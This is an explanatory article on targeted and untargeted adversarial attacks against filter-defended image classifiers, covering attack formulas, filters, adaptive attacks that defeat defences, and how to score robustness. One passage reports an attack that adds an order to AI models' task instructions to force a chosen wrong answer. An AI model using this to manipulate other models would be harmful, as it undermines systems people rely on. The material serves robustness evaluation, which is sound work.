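# Targeted and untargeted attacks on a defended classifier: why the same filter changes accuracy differently, and how to read the two scores

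## Attacks on image classifiers and defences that filter the input

An image classifier is a program that assigns each picture to one class from a fixed list. An adversarial example is a picture that an attacker has altered slightly so that the classifier mislabels it. Some defences filter every picture, for example by blurring or compressing it, before it reaches the classifier. The same filter can restore very different amounts of accuracy depending on whether the attacker wanted any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong answer (a targeted attack).

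Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) reported an early case of a filter restoring more accuracy under a targeted attack than under an untargeted one. In *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, they printed adversarial images, photographed the printouts with a phone and fed the photographs to Inception v3, a classifier trained on the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet photo collection. Printing and photographing degrade an image, so they act as a crude filter. For one comparison, they kept only images that had fooled the classifier with high confidence before printing, so accuracy started at 0%. After printing and photographing, it rose to 60.0% under the untargeted attack and 87.5% under the targeted one, although both attacks had the same limit on the size of the change and took the same number of steps. Accuracy on unaltered pictures photographed alongside them was 93.3% and 95.8% respectively,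 so the quality of the photographs explains little of the gap. With about a hundred images per attack, chance is not a plausible explanation either.

### Logits, norms and the perturbation budget

A classifier computes a score for every class, called a logit, and predicts the class with the highest one. Most networks then convert the logits into probabilities, which doesn't change their order. f(x) denotes the predicted class of an image x, and y denotes the correct class. The margin over a given wrong class is the correct class's logit minus the wrong class's logit, so it is negative when the wrong class has the higher logit. Suppose a photo of a husky scores 9 for "husky", 8 for "malamute" and −2 for "airliner". The margin is 1 over "malamute" and 11 over "airliner", so an attacker who will accept any error has a much easier task than one who needs the classifier to predict "airliner".

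An attacker with no restrictions could simply swap the photo for a picture of an airliner, so a test has to cap the change. The cap is the perturbation budget, written ε, and the altered image x' must satisfy ‖x' − x‖ ≤ ε. The double bars stand for a norm, a way of measuring the size of the change. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe the three in common use:

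- L0 counts the pixels that differ, however large the difference.
- L2 is ordinary Euclidean distance: square every change, add them up, take the root.
- L∞ ("L-infinity") is the largest change to any single pixel value. A budget of 8/255 lets every value in the image move by up to 8 of its 255 brightness steps.

The choice of norm affects what an attack looks like. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, measured the perturbations that several attacks produced on ImageNet. One L0 attack changed about 0.3% of the pixels, by up to roughly nine tenths of the full brightness range, while a simple L∞ attack changed nearly every pixel by less than one hundredth of the range. An attack's budget in one norm is therefore a poor guide to its budget in another, and a published ε is nearly useless without its norm.

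### The two goals

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier f gives the altered image x' any label other than the correct one, y, so that f(x') ≠ y. A targeted attack succeeds only if f(x') = t, where t is a wrong class that the attacker chose beforehand. Every targeted success therefore also meets the untargeted goal, but an image pushed towards t can end up in a third class, where it counts as a misclassification but not as a targeted success.

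The difficulty of a targeted attack depends on how the target class t is chosen. Carlini and Wagner draw it at random, or try every wrong class and report the easiest or the hardest to reach. Xu and colleagues use the next label in the list and, separately, the class to which the classifier assigns the lowest probability. Kurakin and colleagues also use the least likely class, because ImageNet contains many very similar classes and an untargeted attack often produces only uninteresting errors, such as confusing two breeds of sled dog.

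### How the attacks work

All the attacks below assume access to the classifier's internals. They use its gradient, which measures how a small change to each pixel value would alter the output. Most of them use the gradient of the loss J(x, y), which training minimises and which is large when the classifier gives class y a low probability.

**FGSM**, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, move every pixel value by exactly ε in whichever direction raises the loss for the correct class:

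x' = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y))

*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) also describes a targeted form, which lowers the loss for the target class t instead: x' = x − ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, t)). Such a crude step works because images have so many values. If a score is a weighted sum of n inputs and the average size of the weights is m, changing each input by ε in the worst direction shifts the score by εmn, which grows with n even though the change per pixel stays tiny.

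**BIM**, the basic iterative method, repeats the FGSM step at a smaller size and clips the result after each step so that no pixel value differs from the original by more than ε. In the print-and-photograph experiment, with ε = 16 on the 0–255 scale, the attack took 20 steps of one brightness level each. The targeted version flips the sign and uses t, as before. **PGD**, projected gradient descent, is nearly the same procedure but usually starts from a random point inside the budget. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted PGD from many such points and found that the runs ended at very similar loss values. They took this as evidence that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better.

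**DeepFool** (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) tries to change an image's label by moving it across the nearest decision boundary, the surface where a wrong class's logit equals that of the current prediction. At each step, it treats the classifier as linear around the current image and estimates the distance to each wrong class's boundary by dividing the gap between the two logits by how fast that gap changes as the image moves. It steps to the closest boundary, recomputes, and stops as soon as the label changes. It then enlarges the perturbation by 2% so that the image crosses the boundary. The attacker cannot choose the new class, and *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), the manual for a widely used attack toolkit, lists DeepFool as untargeted only.

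The **Carlini-Wagner (CW)** attacks also seek a small change, but by optimisation. The L2 version minimises

‖δ‖² + c · max(G, −κ)

where δ is the perturbation and G is the highest logit among the other classes minus the logit of t. While another class leads, G is positive and the second term pushes the image towards t. With κ = 0, the setting that Carlini and Wagner use, that push vanishes once t draws level, and only the first term remains, pulling the image back towards the original. A search over c finds the weakest push that still succeeds. A larger κ makes the attack continue until t leads by κ, which gives a more confident error at the price of a larger change. The original attacks are targeted; an untargeted version replaces G with the correct class's logit minus the highest wrong one.

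| Attack | Family | Goals | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Fixed-budget | Both | L∞ |
| BIM, PGD | Fixed-budget | Both | Usually L∞ |
| DeepFool | Minimal-distortion | Untargeted only | Usually L2 |
| CW (κ = 0) | Minimal-distortion | Both | L0, L2 or L∞ |

A fixed-budget attack pushes the image as far past the decision boundary as its distortion budget allows, while a minimal-distortion attack stops just over the boundary. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines robustness separately for each, as the worst loss within a given budget for the first and the smallest change that causes an error for the second.

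The same filter can restore much more accuracy against some untargeted attacks than against others. *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) puts a random resizing filter in front of Inception v3 and tests it only against untargeted attacks. Without the filter, accuracy was 33.0% under FGSM (ε = 10) and 0% under both DeepFool and CW. With it, accuracy was 52.4% under FGSM, 98.3% under DeepFool and 96.9% under CW. Xie and colleagues attribute the difference to iterative attacks overfitting the network they were computed on. That may be part of it, but DeepFool and CW, unlike FGSM, also stop at the decision boundary, and this experiment cannot separate the two explanations. Still, it shows that filtered accuracy can differ by more than 40 points between attacks with the same goal. Comparing an untargeted FGSM score with a targeted CW score therefore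 changes both the attack method and its goal.

The family also depends on the settings, so an attack's name is not enough to classify it. In *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations*, Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) ran CW with κ = 0 and then scaled the resulting perturbation up to a chosen size, which moves the image well past the boundary. Conversely, a BIM implementation that stops at the first wrong label behaves much like a minimal-distortion attack.

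### What the filters do to an image

Guo and colleagues write a filtered classifier as h(g(x)), where the filter g changes the image and the classifier h labels the result. For a defended system, f(x) in the definitions above means h(g(x)).

**Bit-depth reduction** rounds every pixel value to a coarser scale. With 3 bits there are eight levels, spaced 1/7 (about 0.143) apart on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding a perturbation of 8/255 (about 0.031) to a pixel at 0.45 has no effect after rounding, because the pixel becomes 0.429 either way. A pixel at 0.49 also rounds to 0.429, but it rounds to 0.571 with the perturbation added, so the filter makes the change more than four times larger. Xu and colleagues point out that, in the extreme case, an image that looks uniformly grey, with pixels at 0.49 and 0.51, can turn into any black-and-white picture after 1-bit rounding.

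**Median smoothing** replaces each pixel with the median of a small window around it, typically 2×2 or 3×3. This removes isolated odd pixels and mostly preserves edges, so it is well suited to defending against L0 attacks. On the small colour images of the CIFAR-10 dataset, Xu and colleagues found that a 2×2 median raised accuracy under a targeted L0 version of CW from 0% to 88%, while 4-bit rounding raised it to only 7%. The median filter also lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 94.84% to 89.29%.

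**JPEG compression** converts small blocks of the image into frequency components and rounds them, more coarsely at lower quality settings. The rounding first removes fine, low-contrast detail, which largely makes up adversarial perturbations.

**Random resizing** moves the perturbation out of alignment. Xie and colleagues scale a 299-pixel-wide image to a random width between 299 and 330 pixels, then place it at a random position in a 331-pixel-wide frame of zeros. This gives 12,528 possible layouts, and the attacker cannot know which one the classifier will receive.

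**Diffusion purification** rebuilds the incoming image with a diffusion model, an image generator that has learned to remove noise step by step. In *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) add random noise to the image and then use the model to clean it up, a method they call DiffPure. They prove that clean and attacked images become statistically harder to tell apart as the noise grows. Too much noise also wipes out the object in the picture, so there must be enough to obscure the attack but not so much that the object is lost.

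*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that purifiers seldom restore the original image and mostly weaken or redirect the perturbation. It also finds that smoothing and JPEG leave a clean image nearly unchanged, whereas diffusion purifiers alter it substantially. Those changes can lower accuracy. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026), Lin, Guo and colleagues tested purifiers in front of a current vision-language model, one that reads images and answers questions about them. Shrinking photographs to the purifier's input size of 256×256 pixels lowered accuracy on questions about text in the pictures by 35.7 points. Running a purifier with the same noise levels in tiles at full resolution lowered it by 4.0 points.

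Adversarial training changes h itself by generating adversarial examples during training and teaching the network to label them correctly. Mądry and colleagues formulate this as a min-max problem, in which an inner attack searches for the change within the budget that gives the highest loss, and an outer loop adjusts the network's weights to reduce that loss. This moves the decision boundaries away from the training images. A filter changes the image and leaves h unchanged, so it can go in front of an existing classifier without retraining.

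### Attackers who ignore the filter and attackers who include it

In a filter-unaware attack, the attacker computes x' against the bare classifier h, and the tester then passes x' through g and records the label. Xie and colleagues call this a "vanilla" attack, Guo and colleagues call it a "gray-box" attack, and Carlini and colleagues discuss it as the "zero-knowledge" setting. The filter results above from Xie's, Guo's and Xu's groups come from such attacks, as does the photograph experiment, where nobody adjusted the images to survive a camera. These scores measure how well a perturbation built for h alone still works when the input is filtered. Carlini and colleagues regard resistance to these attacks as a bare minimum that gives no evidence of resistance to later ones, which seems right for any claim about security.

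An adaptive attack is designed against the filter and classifier together, h(g(x)), and can succeed much more often than one that ignores the filter. Lin and colleagues cite a test on a vision-language model in which JPEG compression cut the attack's success rate from 93.3% to 21.6%. When the attacker optimised through the compression step, the success rate rose to 53.3%.

Adaptive attacks vary widely in how much effort goes into them. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues re-examined thirteen published defences and defeated all of them. Nearly all had already been tested by their own designers with some adaptive attack. DiffPure's designers also attacked their full system, using an approximate method to compute gradients through the purifier, and reported 70.64% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ budget of 8/255. In *Memory Efficient Full-gradient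 Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, Du, Hill and Cai (2026) computed the gradients exactly and reduced the accuracy to 45.69%.

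## Choosing the attack goal that tests a robustness claim

A robustness claim is worth testing only if some result could prove it wrong. Carlini and colleagues therefore want every defence to come with a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. What the attacker wants determines whether the test should be targeted or untargeted. Suppose the designer of a filter claims that no change of up to 8/255 per pixel value will make the system mislabel a photo. A single husky photo labelled "malamute" after such a change refutes this, so the test should be untargeted. If the designer claims only that nobody can make the system label a photo "stop sign" when it doesn't show one, the malamute error doesn't refute the claim, and the test has to target "stop sign".

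| Claim | Result that refutes it | Attack goal |
|---|---|---|
| No allowed change causes an error | Any wrong label | Untargeted |
| No allowed change produces class t | Label t on an image of another class | Targeted at t |
| No allowed change turns a class in set S into a class in set T | Any label from T on an image from S | Every class in T |
| This attack can force any label | A wrong class that it cannot reach | Targeted at the hardest class |

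Carlini and colleagues also expect attackers to stay within the stated claim. If a defence is claimed to be safe up to an L2 distance of 1.5, an attack that exceeds that limit may be useful research but does not break the defence. By the same logic, an untargeted error does not break a claim about one target class, though it may show that the claim is too narrow to be very useful.

### Resisting every error means resisting every target

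Let x be an image with correct class y, and let B be the set of all images within the budget. Suppose the system f assigns the label y to every image in B. A targeted attack needs an x' in B with f(x') = t, where t ≠ y is the attacker's target class, so no such x' exists for any t.

An image that resists a targeted attack may still be vulnerable to an untargeted one. For example, a small change to a husky photo may make the classifier label it "malamute" even if no allowed change makes it "airliner". An image is safe from untargeted attacks only if no allowed change can move it into any wrong class, so a tester can also run an untargeted test by running one targeted attack per wrong class (a multi-targeted attack).

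The same argument orders the accuracies. Define the true untargeted accuracy as the share of test images for which B contains no error at all. Those images keep their correct label under any targeted attack, since the attack has to return something from B. The remaining images may or may not keep theirs. Hence:

true untargeted accuracy ≤ accuracy under any targeted attack with the same budget

For example, suppose that 30 of 100 photos are classified correctly under every perturbation within the budget, so the true untargeted accuracy is 30%. Suppose also that for 20 of the other 70, some perturbation within the budget produces a randomly drawn target class. A perfect targeted attack then succeeds on those 20 photos. Accuracy under that attack can be anywhere from 30% to 80%, depending on how many of the remaining 50 photos are classified correctly rather than as some third class.

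If a filter has a random step, f(x') can differ between runs, so the true untargeted accuracy on an image is then the lowest probability of a correct answer at any point in B. A targeted attack also picks a point in B, so it cannot push the probability below that minimum.

The inequality is guaranteed only for the true untargeted accuracy. A real untargeted attack can miss errors that exist, so the accuracy it measures is only an upper bound on the true figure and can come out above a targeted score. The inequality holds however weak the targeted attack is. Both attacks must have the same budget in the same norm and run on the same images, because an untargeted score for a whole test set puts no limit on a targeted score for speed-limit signs alone. Finally, f must be the complete system h(g(x)), so the best possible untargeted attack takes the filter into account.

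A filter-unaware test breaks that last condition, so either accuracy can be higher. Suppose an untargeted attack on the bare classifier h changes a photo's label from husky to malamute, and the filter restores the correct label. A targeted attack on h changes the same photo's label to airliner, and the label stays airliner after filtering. On this photo, filtered accuracy is 100% under the untargeted attack and 0% under the targeted one. This doesn't contradict the proof, because the airliner image lies within the budget, so the true untargeted accuracy of the filtered system is 0%. An untargeted attacker who ignored the filter had no reason to look for that image. In the print-and-photograph experiment, accuracy did recover more under the targeted attack, but the proof doesn't guarantee that result.

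Randomised smoothing, a defence that comes with a proof, makes it possible to put distances on the implication. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the image, labels each copy and outputs the most common label. Let p_y be the probability that a noisy copy receives the correct label, and p_k the probability that it receives class k. If the correct label is the most common, no change with an L2 size below

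r = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p_y) − Φ⁻¹(max p_k)]

can alter the output. The maximum runs over all wrong classes, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching point on the standard normal curve. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing*, replace the maximum with p_t, which gives a distance within which no attack can reach class t. Since p_t is never larger than the maximum, this distance is never shorter than r. For a set of target classes, the guaranteed distance falls between the two. With σ = 0.5, a correct class at 80%, a runner-up at 15% and a target at 1%, the guarantee extends to 0.47 against any error and to 0.79 against the target. At a budget of 0.6, then, the proof rules out the target but not every other error.

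### Which goal is "stronger"

Tramèr and colleagues describe a convention in which papers that propose attacks mostly report targeted results, while those that propose defences mostly report untargeted ones. Each reports the harder result for its purpose, since an attack that can force a chosen label can also cause an error, and a model that resists every error also resists every target. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) follows the convention for attack papers on ImageNet, where it uses random targets, but says in a footnote that showing robustness to untargeted attacks is the harder task for a defender.

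The literature can seem contradictory about which attack is stronger because papers use "strong" in different senses. Carlini and Wagner call untargeted attacks "strictly less powerful" than targeted ones and leave them out of their method, while Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, call targeted attacks "much weaker".

For Carlini and Wagner, a successful targeted attack proves more than an untargeted one, because reaching a chosen class is harder and is evidence of more control over the classifier. Their L2 attack succeeded on every ImageNet image they tried, whatever the goal, but harder goals required larger changes to the image. The mean L2 distortion was 0.32 for an untargeted attack, 0.96 for a random target and 2.22 for the least likely class.

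Kurakin and colleagues scored a contest in which teams submitted programs to fool defences they could neither inspect nor query. The programs attacked 5,000 secret images, with an L∞ budget set between 4/255 and 16/255. An untargeted attack earned a point for any wrong label, and a targeted attack only for the assigned one. The best untargeted entry scored 0.78 and the best targeted entry 0.40. So when the budget is fixed, targeted attacks succeed less often. Carlini and Wagner's distortions are consistent with this. An L2 budget of 0.5 would exceed their mean for untargeted attacks but would be only about half their mean for random targets.

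Lindqvist (2021), in *Target Training Does Adversarial Training Without Adversarial Samples*, treats the two statements as a conflict and tries to settle it by experiment. On an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier with 84.3% accuracy on clean images, PGD reduced accuracy to 10.9% when untargeted and 44.9% with random targets, which is the expected order. The L2 version of CW with κ = 0 left accuracy at 8.5% when untargeted and 84.0% with random targets. The second figure is harder to believe. Carlini and Wagner's own attack reached random targets for all the CIFAR-10 images in their test, and every such success is also an error, so accuracy should have fallen to almost zero. Because it barely fell at all, I suspect the attack's settings or code more than its targeted goal.

 

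Lindqvist also takes the competition as evidence that even "worst-case" targeted attacks, those aimed at the hardest class, are weak. But the competition's "worst score" is an attack's success rate against the defence that resisted it best. Every targeted entry had a worst score of 0, so each faced at least one defence against which it never produced the assigned label. The organisers supplied the target classes, and nobody searched for the hardest one.

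A "stronger" attack could mean one with a harder goal or one that lowers accuracy more, so it is clearer to say which. Targeted attacks have the harder goal, but untargeted attacks, if done well, lower accuracy at least as much.

### Easiest, random and hardest targets

How much harder the targeted goal is depends on the target class. Carlini and Wagner call the easiest class the best case, a random class the average case and the hardest class the worst case. These names take the attacker's point of view, so the best case is the worst one for the defender. With perfect attacks, the best case is equivalent to an untargeted attack, because the easiest wrong class to reach is also the nearest error. They describe an untargeted attack as a quicker but often less accurate alternative to attacking every target and keeping the closest result.

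The choice of target class can decide whether an attack appears to work. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner ran FGSM with whatever ε it needed, and it succeeded on 99% of images in the best case, 51% in the average case and 1% in the worst case. Their own L2 attack always succeeded, but its mean distortion rose from 0.17 to 0.33 to 0.51 across the same three cases. A published "targeted accuracy" that leaves out the rule for choosing targets could refer to any of these cases.

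The worst case tests whether an attacker can obtain any label they choose, so it suits a paper about an attack. For a defence, surviving the worst case shows only that at least one class is hard to reach, which is very weak evidence of robustness. The average case measures the typical difficulty for an attacker with no particular preference, and it requires one attack per image. The best case is the right test of a general robustness claim, but it takes a lot of computation when there are many classes. On ImageNet, Carlini and Wagner sampled 100 target classes instead of trying all of them, so the easiest class in their sample may not be the easiest overall.

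With only two classes, targeted and untargeted attacks have the same goal. If the labels are "malignant" and "benign", a malignant image has one wrong class, so f(x') ≠ y means the same as f(x') = t. The best, average and worst cases are also the same, as are Xin and colleagues' guaranteed distances. If a two-class test gives different targeted and untargeted accuracies on the same images, the difference must come from how the attacks were run, for instance from their loss functions, step counts or random starts. The direction of the error, malignant to benign or the reverse, can still matter a great deal.

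### When only some errors matter

Malware detection is the standard example. Carlini and colleagues note that a defender may care only about malicious programs that pass as benign. An overall untargeted score also counts benign programs flagged as malicious. A detector that attackers can easily provoke into false alarms, but hardly ever into missing malware, would score poorly even though it still did its main job.

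Zhang and Evans (2018), in *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples*, measure robustness against only the harmful errors. Each entry C_jk in their cost matrix C is the harm done when an attacker gets an image of class j labelled as class k, with zero for a harmless error. Their cost-sensitive robust error covers images from classes with at least one harmful error. It is the share of those images for which their method cannot rule out all the harmful errors within the perturbation budget. When some errors do more harm than others, they add up the C_jk values of the errors they cannot rule out and divide by the number of those images.

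To rule out an error, Zhang and Evans compute a guaranteed lower bound on the correct class's margin over each wrong class. If the bound stays above zero for every costly class, no attack within the budget can cause a costly error. Their training method penalises only the costly errors. They tested it on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, and made up the cost matrices themselves because, they say, neither dataset has an obvious security application.

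Xin and colleagues extended the idea to larger networks and medical images. In their CIFAR-10 results, the score depended strongly on which errors counted. With an L2 budget of 0.5, a classifier with standard training for randomised smoothing had guaranteed protection for 22.3% of images from a sensitive class when every wrong label counted, and for 50.4% when only one did. Training aimed at the errors that counted raised these figures to 54.8% and 92.4%, with slightly higher overall accuracy.

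They also classified skin lesions as benign or malignant, and weighted a missed malignant lesion ten times as heavily as a false alarm. The best of the standard training methods under this weighting reached 82.7% accuracy but recognised only 25.0% of the malignant lesions. Cost-sensitive training left accuracy about the same, at 83.2%, but raised the share of malignant lesions recognised to 41.3%. The share of sensitive images with guaranteed protection rose from 21.1% to 34.4%. These figures are still low for a medical system, but they show an improvement that overall accuracy barely reflects.

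Someone testing a filter can use a cost matrix without any of the proofs. They can run a targeted attack for each costly pair of classes and weight the successes by cost. The result is an estimate rather than a guarantee, because a better attack could make it worse.

### Attacks from one group of classes to another

Some attackers have several acceptable targets. In *Group-based Robustness*, Lin, Lucas and colleagues (2023) give the example of an attacker who wants self-driving cars to brake suddenly. The attacker alters speed-limit signs so that cars read them as an order to stop or as a limit no more than half the real one. Seven wrong classes achieve this for a 120 km/h sign, but only three do for a 20 km/h sign. For this attacker, an untargeted test counts too many errors as successes, and a test with one target counts too few.

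In the simplest version of their measure, S is the set of classes the attacker starts from and T is the set of classes the attacker wants. An attack succeeds if an image from S receives any label in T. The goal is untargeted if T contains every wrong class and targeted if T contains only one class. The full definition also covers attacks that need several successes at once. For example, if a bank vault opens only when a face-recognition system identifies three different members of staff, burglars need three successful impersonations, so a success rate per image does not measure the risk.

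To see whether the usual scores already reflect this risk, Lin and colleagues trained traffic-sign classifiers in batches of 100, with the classifiers in each batch differing only in their random starting weights. Within most batches, group-based robustness had an absolute correlation below 0.4 with each of accuracy, untargeted robustness and targeted robustness. So the usual scores are a poor way to choose between near-identical models when the threat is a particular group attack. The result is weaker evidence about models that differ widely, because scores within a batch have little room to vary. For each image, safety from every error still implies safety from every class in T.

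The most thorough way to measure group-based robustness is to run a separate targeted attack for each class in T and count a success if any of them works. With 50 target classes, this took about 279 seconds per batch of ten ImageNet pictures under an L2 budget. Lin and colleagues' faster alternative runs a single attack that minimises

Σ ReLU(Z_i + δ − max Z_t)

where the sum runs over the classes i outside T, the maximum runs over the classes t inside it, Z stands for a logit and δ is a tiny constant. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so the total reaches zero only when some class in T leads every class outside it. At each step, the attack pushes towards whichever class in T currently has the highest logit.

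This took about 5 seconds per batch. Together with a second loss of the same kind, it achieved between 0.62 and 1.15 times the success rate of the exhaustive method on ImageNet, and at least seven times that of an attack on one random member of T. But on a dataset of faces, the success rate was as low as 0.30 times the exhaustive rate. The shortcut is convenient for generating attacks during training, but a defender who relies on it for the final score could miss most of the successful attacks.

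Lin and colleagues used a fast group attack in training. Their defence trains the network not to classify attacked images from S as anyone in T, without penalising it for mistaking one burglar for another. They tested it on the vault scenario with four random choices of five burglars and five staff, allowing the same burglar to impersonate more than one person. In the most favourable case, robustness rose from 0.25 to 0.89, the source of their headline 3.52-fold gain. The original defence reached 0.31 when given the same extra round of training, so the fairer comparison is 0.31 with 0.89. In the other three cases, robustness rose from 0.27 to 0.65, from 0.84 to 0.97 and from 0.73 to 0.84. Average accuracy on unaltered faces stayed at 98% or 99%. However, S and T must be known in advance, and these scores do not measure robustness against a burglar who wants to be mistaken for someone outside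 T.

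## Counting correct, target-class and other-class predictions

Once the attack goal fits the claim, the tester runs the attack and counts the labels. Under a targeted attack, every label is the correct class, the target class or some other class. As shares of the attacked images, these add up to one:

A + T + O = 1

A is the accuracy under attack, T is the targeted success rate and O is the share of images given a wrong label other than the target. An untargeted attack has no target class, so its success rate is 1 − A. A targeted attack fails on a share 1 − T of the images. This share equals A + O, so it can be well above the accuracy, because a filter can prevent the target-class prediction and still leave the label wrong.

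O can be negligible when a strong attack runs against the exact system under test. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked an ImageNet classifier trained to give similar logits to clean and attacked versions of a picture. With random targets and an L∞ budget of 16/255, T was 98.6% and A was 0.6%, so O was 0.8%. Weaker attacks can leave a larger O. Lan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DecisionRobust*, tested AI models that choose an answer from a list. One attack changed the task instructions by adding an order to pick a particular wrong answer. On the model Bosun, it turned 14.6% of initially correct answers into wrong ones, but only 7.5% into the answer the attacker wanted.

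### A filter that stops the attack but not the errors

Filtering can make O much larger than T. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) tested 2×2 median smoothing against the L2, L∞ and L0 versions of CW in *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples*. They used the first 1,000 test images from each of CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and ran each attack both untargeted and aimed at the next label in the list. They did not adapt the attacks to the filter. Before smoothing, accuracy was at most 0.1% in every case, and the targeted attacks produced the target label on at least 99.9% of images.

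The results after smoothing are below. The other-class column follows from the identity above.

| Dataset | CW attack | Targeted: correct | Targeted: target class | Targeted: other class | Untargeted: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | L2 | 87.9% | 2.2% | 9.9% | 90.4% |
| MNIST | L∞ | 93.6% | 1.1% | 5.3% | 94.2% |
| MNIST | L0 | 75.8% | 5.7% | 18.5% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2 | 67.2% | 3.3% | 29.5% | 68.2% |
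| CIFAR-10 | L∞ | 67.0% | 3.7% | 29.3% | 66.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | L0 | 70.2% | 2.8% | 27.0% | 70.6% |

For the L2 attack on CIFAR-10, targeted success fell from 100% to 3.3%, while accuracy rose from 0% to only 67.2%. Xu and colleagues lead with the fall in targeted success to below 6% for every attack. That is accurate, but readers who take it to mean accuracy above 94% will greatly overestimate accuracy on CIFAR-10.

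On MNIST, accuracy after filtering is lower under the targeted attack than under the untargeted one in all three rows, perhaps because a targeted attack needs a larger change and more of it remains after smoothing. This is the opposite of the print-and-photograph result. On CIFAR-10, the two accuracies are within about a point of each other.

### Which baseline to subtract

Many of the CIFAR-10 errors need no attacker. On clean images, accuracy was 78.3% without the filter and 73.0% with it, so the filtered system mislabels about 27% of images before anyone attacks it. The total loss under the targeted L2 attack therefore has two parts:

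(78.3 − 73.0) + (73.0 − 67.2) = 5.3 + 5.8 = 11.1 points

The filter alone lowers accuracy by 5.3 points, whether or not there is an attack. The attack lowers it by another 5.8 points. An attack's remaining effect after filtering is the filtered classifier's clean accuracy minus its accuracy under attack. For the untargeted L2 attack, this difference is 4.8 points.

The choice of baseline can reverse a comparison. Under the targeted L0 attack, the filtered MNIST classifier is more accurate than the filtered CIFAR-10 one, at 75.8% against 70.2%. But relative to clean accuracy with the filter, the attack lowers accuracy by 23.6 points on MNIST, from 99.4%, and by only 2.8 points on CIFAR-10, from 73.0%.

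Targeted success needs a baseline too, because the classifier gives some clean images the target label. On CIFAR-10, it misclassifies 27% of clean images. If those errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, 3% of clean images would receive the next label. The measured targeted success rates of 2.8% to 3.7% are about the same, so smoothing may have removed nearly all of the attacks' ability to move images into the target class. On MNIST, an even spread would give less than 0.1% of clean images the target label, compared with 5.7% under the L0 attack. Real errors are not spread evenly, so a tester should count how often the filtered system gives clean images the target label.

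A filter's gain is the attacked accuracy with the filter minus the attacked accuracy without it. The two CIFAR-10 gains under L2 equal the filtered accuracies because the attacks left no predictions correct. In their longer study, Xu and colleagues ran JSMA, an attack that changes a few influential pixels, on 100 MNIST images. It reached the target class on 71% of them and left 27% correct. Smoothing raised accuracy from 27% to 62%, a gain of 35 points.

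*Defenses Against Multi-Sticker Physical Domain Attacks on Classifiers* (2021) uses a "defense rate", the share of attacked images misclassified before the defence that the defence corrects. If smoothing spoiled none of the 27 correct JSMA images, it corrected 35 of the other 73, a defence rate of 48%. The same result could then be reported as 62% accuracy, a 35-point gain or a 48% defence rate.

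### Which images to count

Papers differ on whether an image must be correctly classified before the attack, as Carlini and colleagues point out. In the short note, the undefended CIFAR-10 classifier mislabelled 217 of the 1,000 images before the attack. An untargeted attacker has already succeeded on those images, while a targeted attacker usually still has to get them classified as the target class.

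The number of successful attacks can depend on how success is defined. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality*, distinguish attacks that change the classifier's prediction from attacks that result in an incorrect label. An attack that changes an image's label from wrong to right succeeds under the first definition and fails under the second. The definitions agree for images the classifier labelled correctly before the attack, which is a good reason to score those images separately.

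Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, mix the denominators. They calculate accuracy and targeted success over all N test images, but untargeted success only over the M images that the defended classifier labels correctly before the attack. Their untargeted success rate, U, therefore isn't 1 − A unless clean accuracy is 100%. If every image that starts out wrong stays wrong, the conversion is

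A = (M/N) · (1 − U)

*Keep It Real* (2025) makes this kind of adjustment for an attack on a diffusion purifier. It reports an average accuracy of 28.1%, or 19.9% after accounting for the model's clean accuracy of 70.7% (0.281 × 0.707 ≈ 0.199).

For the untargeted L2 attack on CIFAR-10, A is 68.2% and M/N is 73.0%, so U is 1 − 0.682/0.730, or 6.6%. The error rate over all images is 31.8%. For the targeted attack, U is 7.9% and the error rate is 32.8%. The error rate measures how often the system is wrong under attack, and U estimates how often the attack makes a correct answer wrong.

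*RobustBlack* (2024) prefers the success rate on initially correct images, because a model's ordinary mistakes would otherwise affect its robustness score. That makes sense for comparing attacks, but it hides the harm a filter does to clean accuracy. A filter that made the classifier misclassify half of all clean images could still score well on the other half. Clean accuracy with the filter therefore has to appear next to any such score.

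The conversion can also understate the attack's success. As *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) notes, attacking a misclassified image sometimes makes its classification correct, which offsets some of the damage in the overall accuracy. In the CIFAR-10 example, the number of correctly classified images falls from 730 to 682. If r images went from wrong to right, 48 + r must have gone from right to wrong. U is then 6.6% if r = 0 and 43.6% if r = 270, the largest possible value. The true figure is probably much nearer 6.6%, but finding it requires results for individual images.

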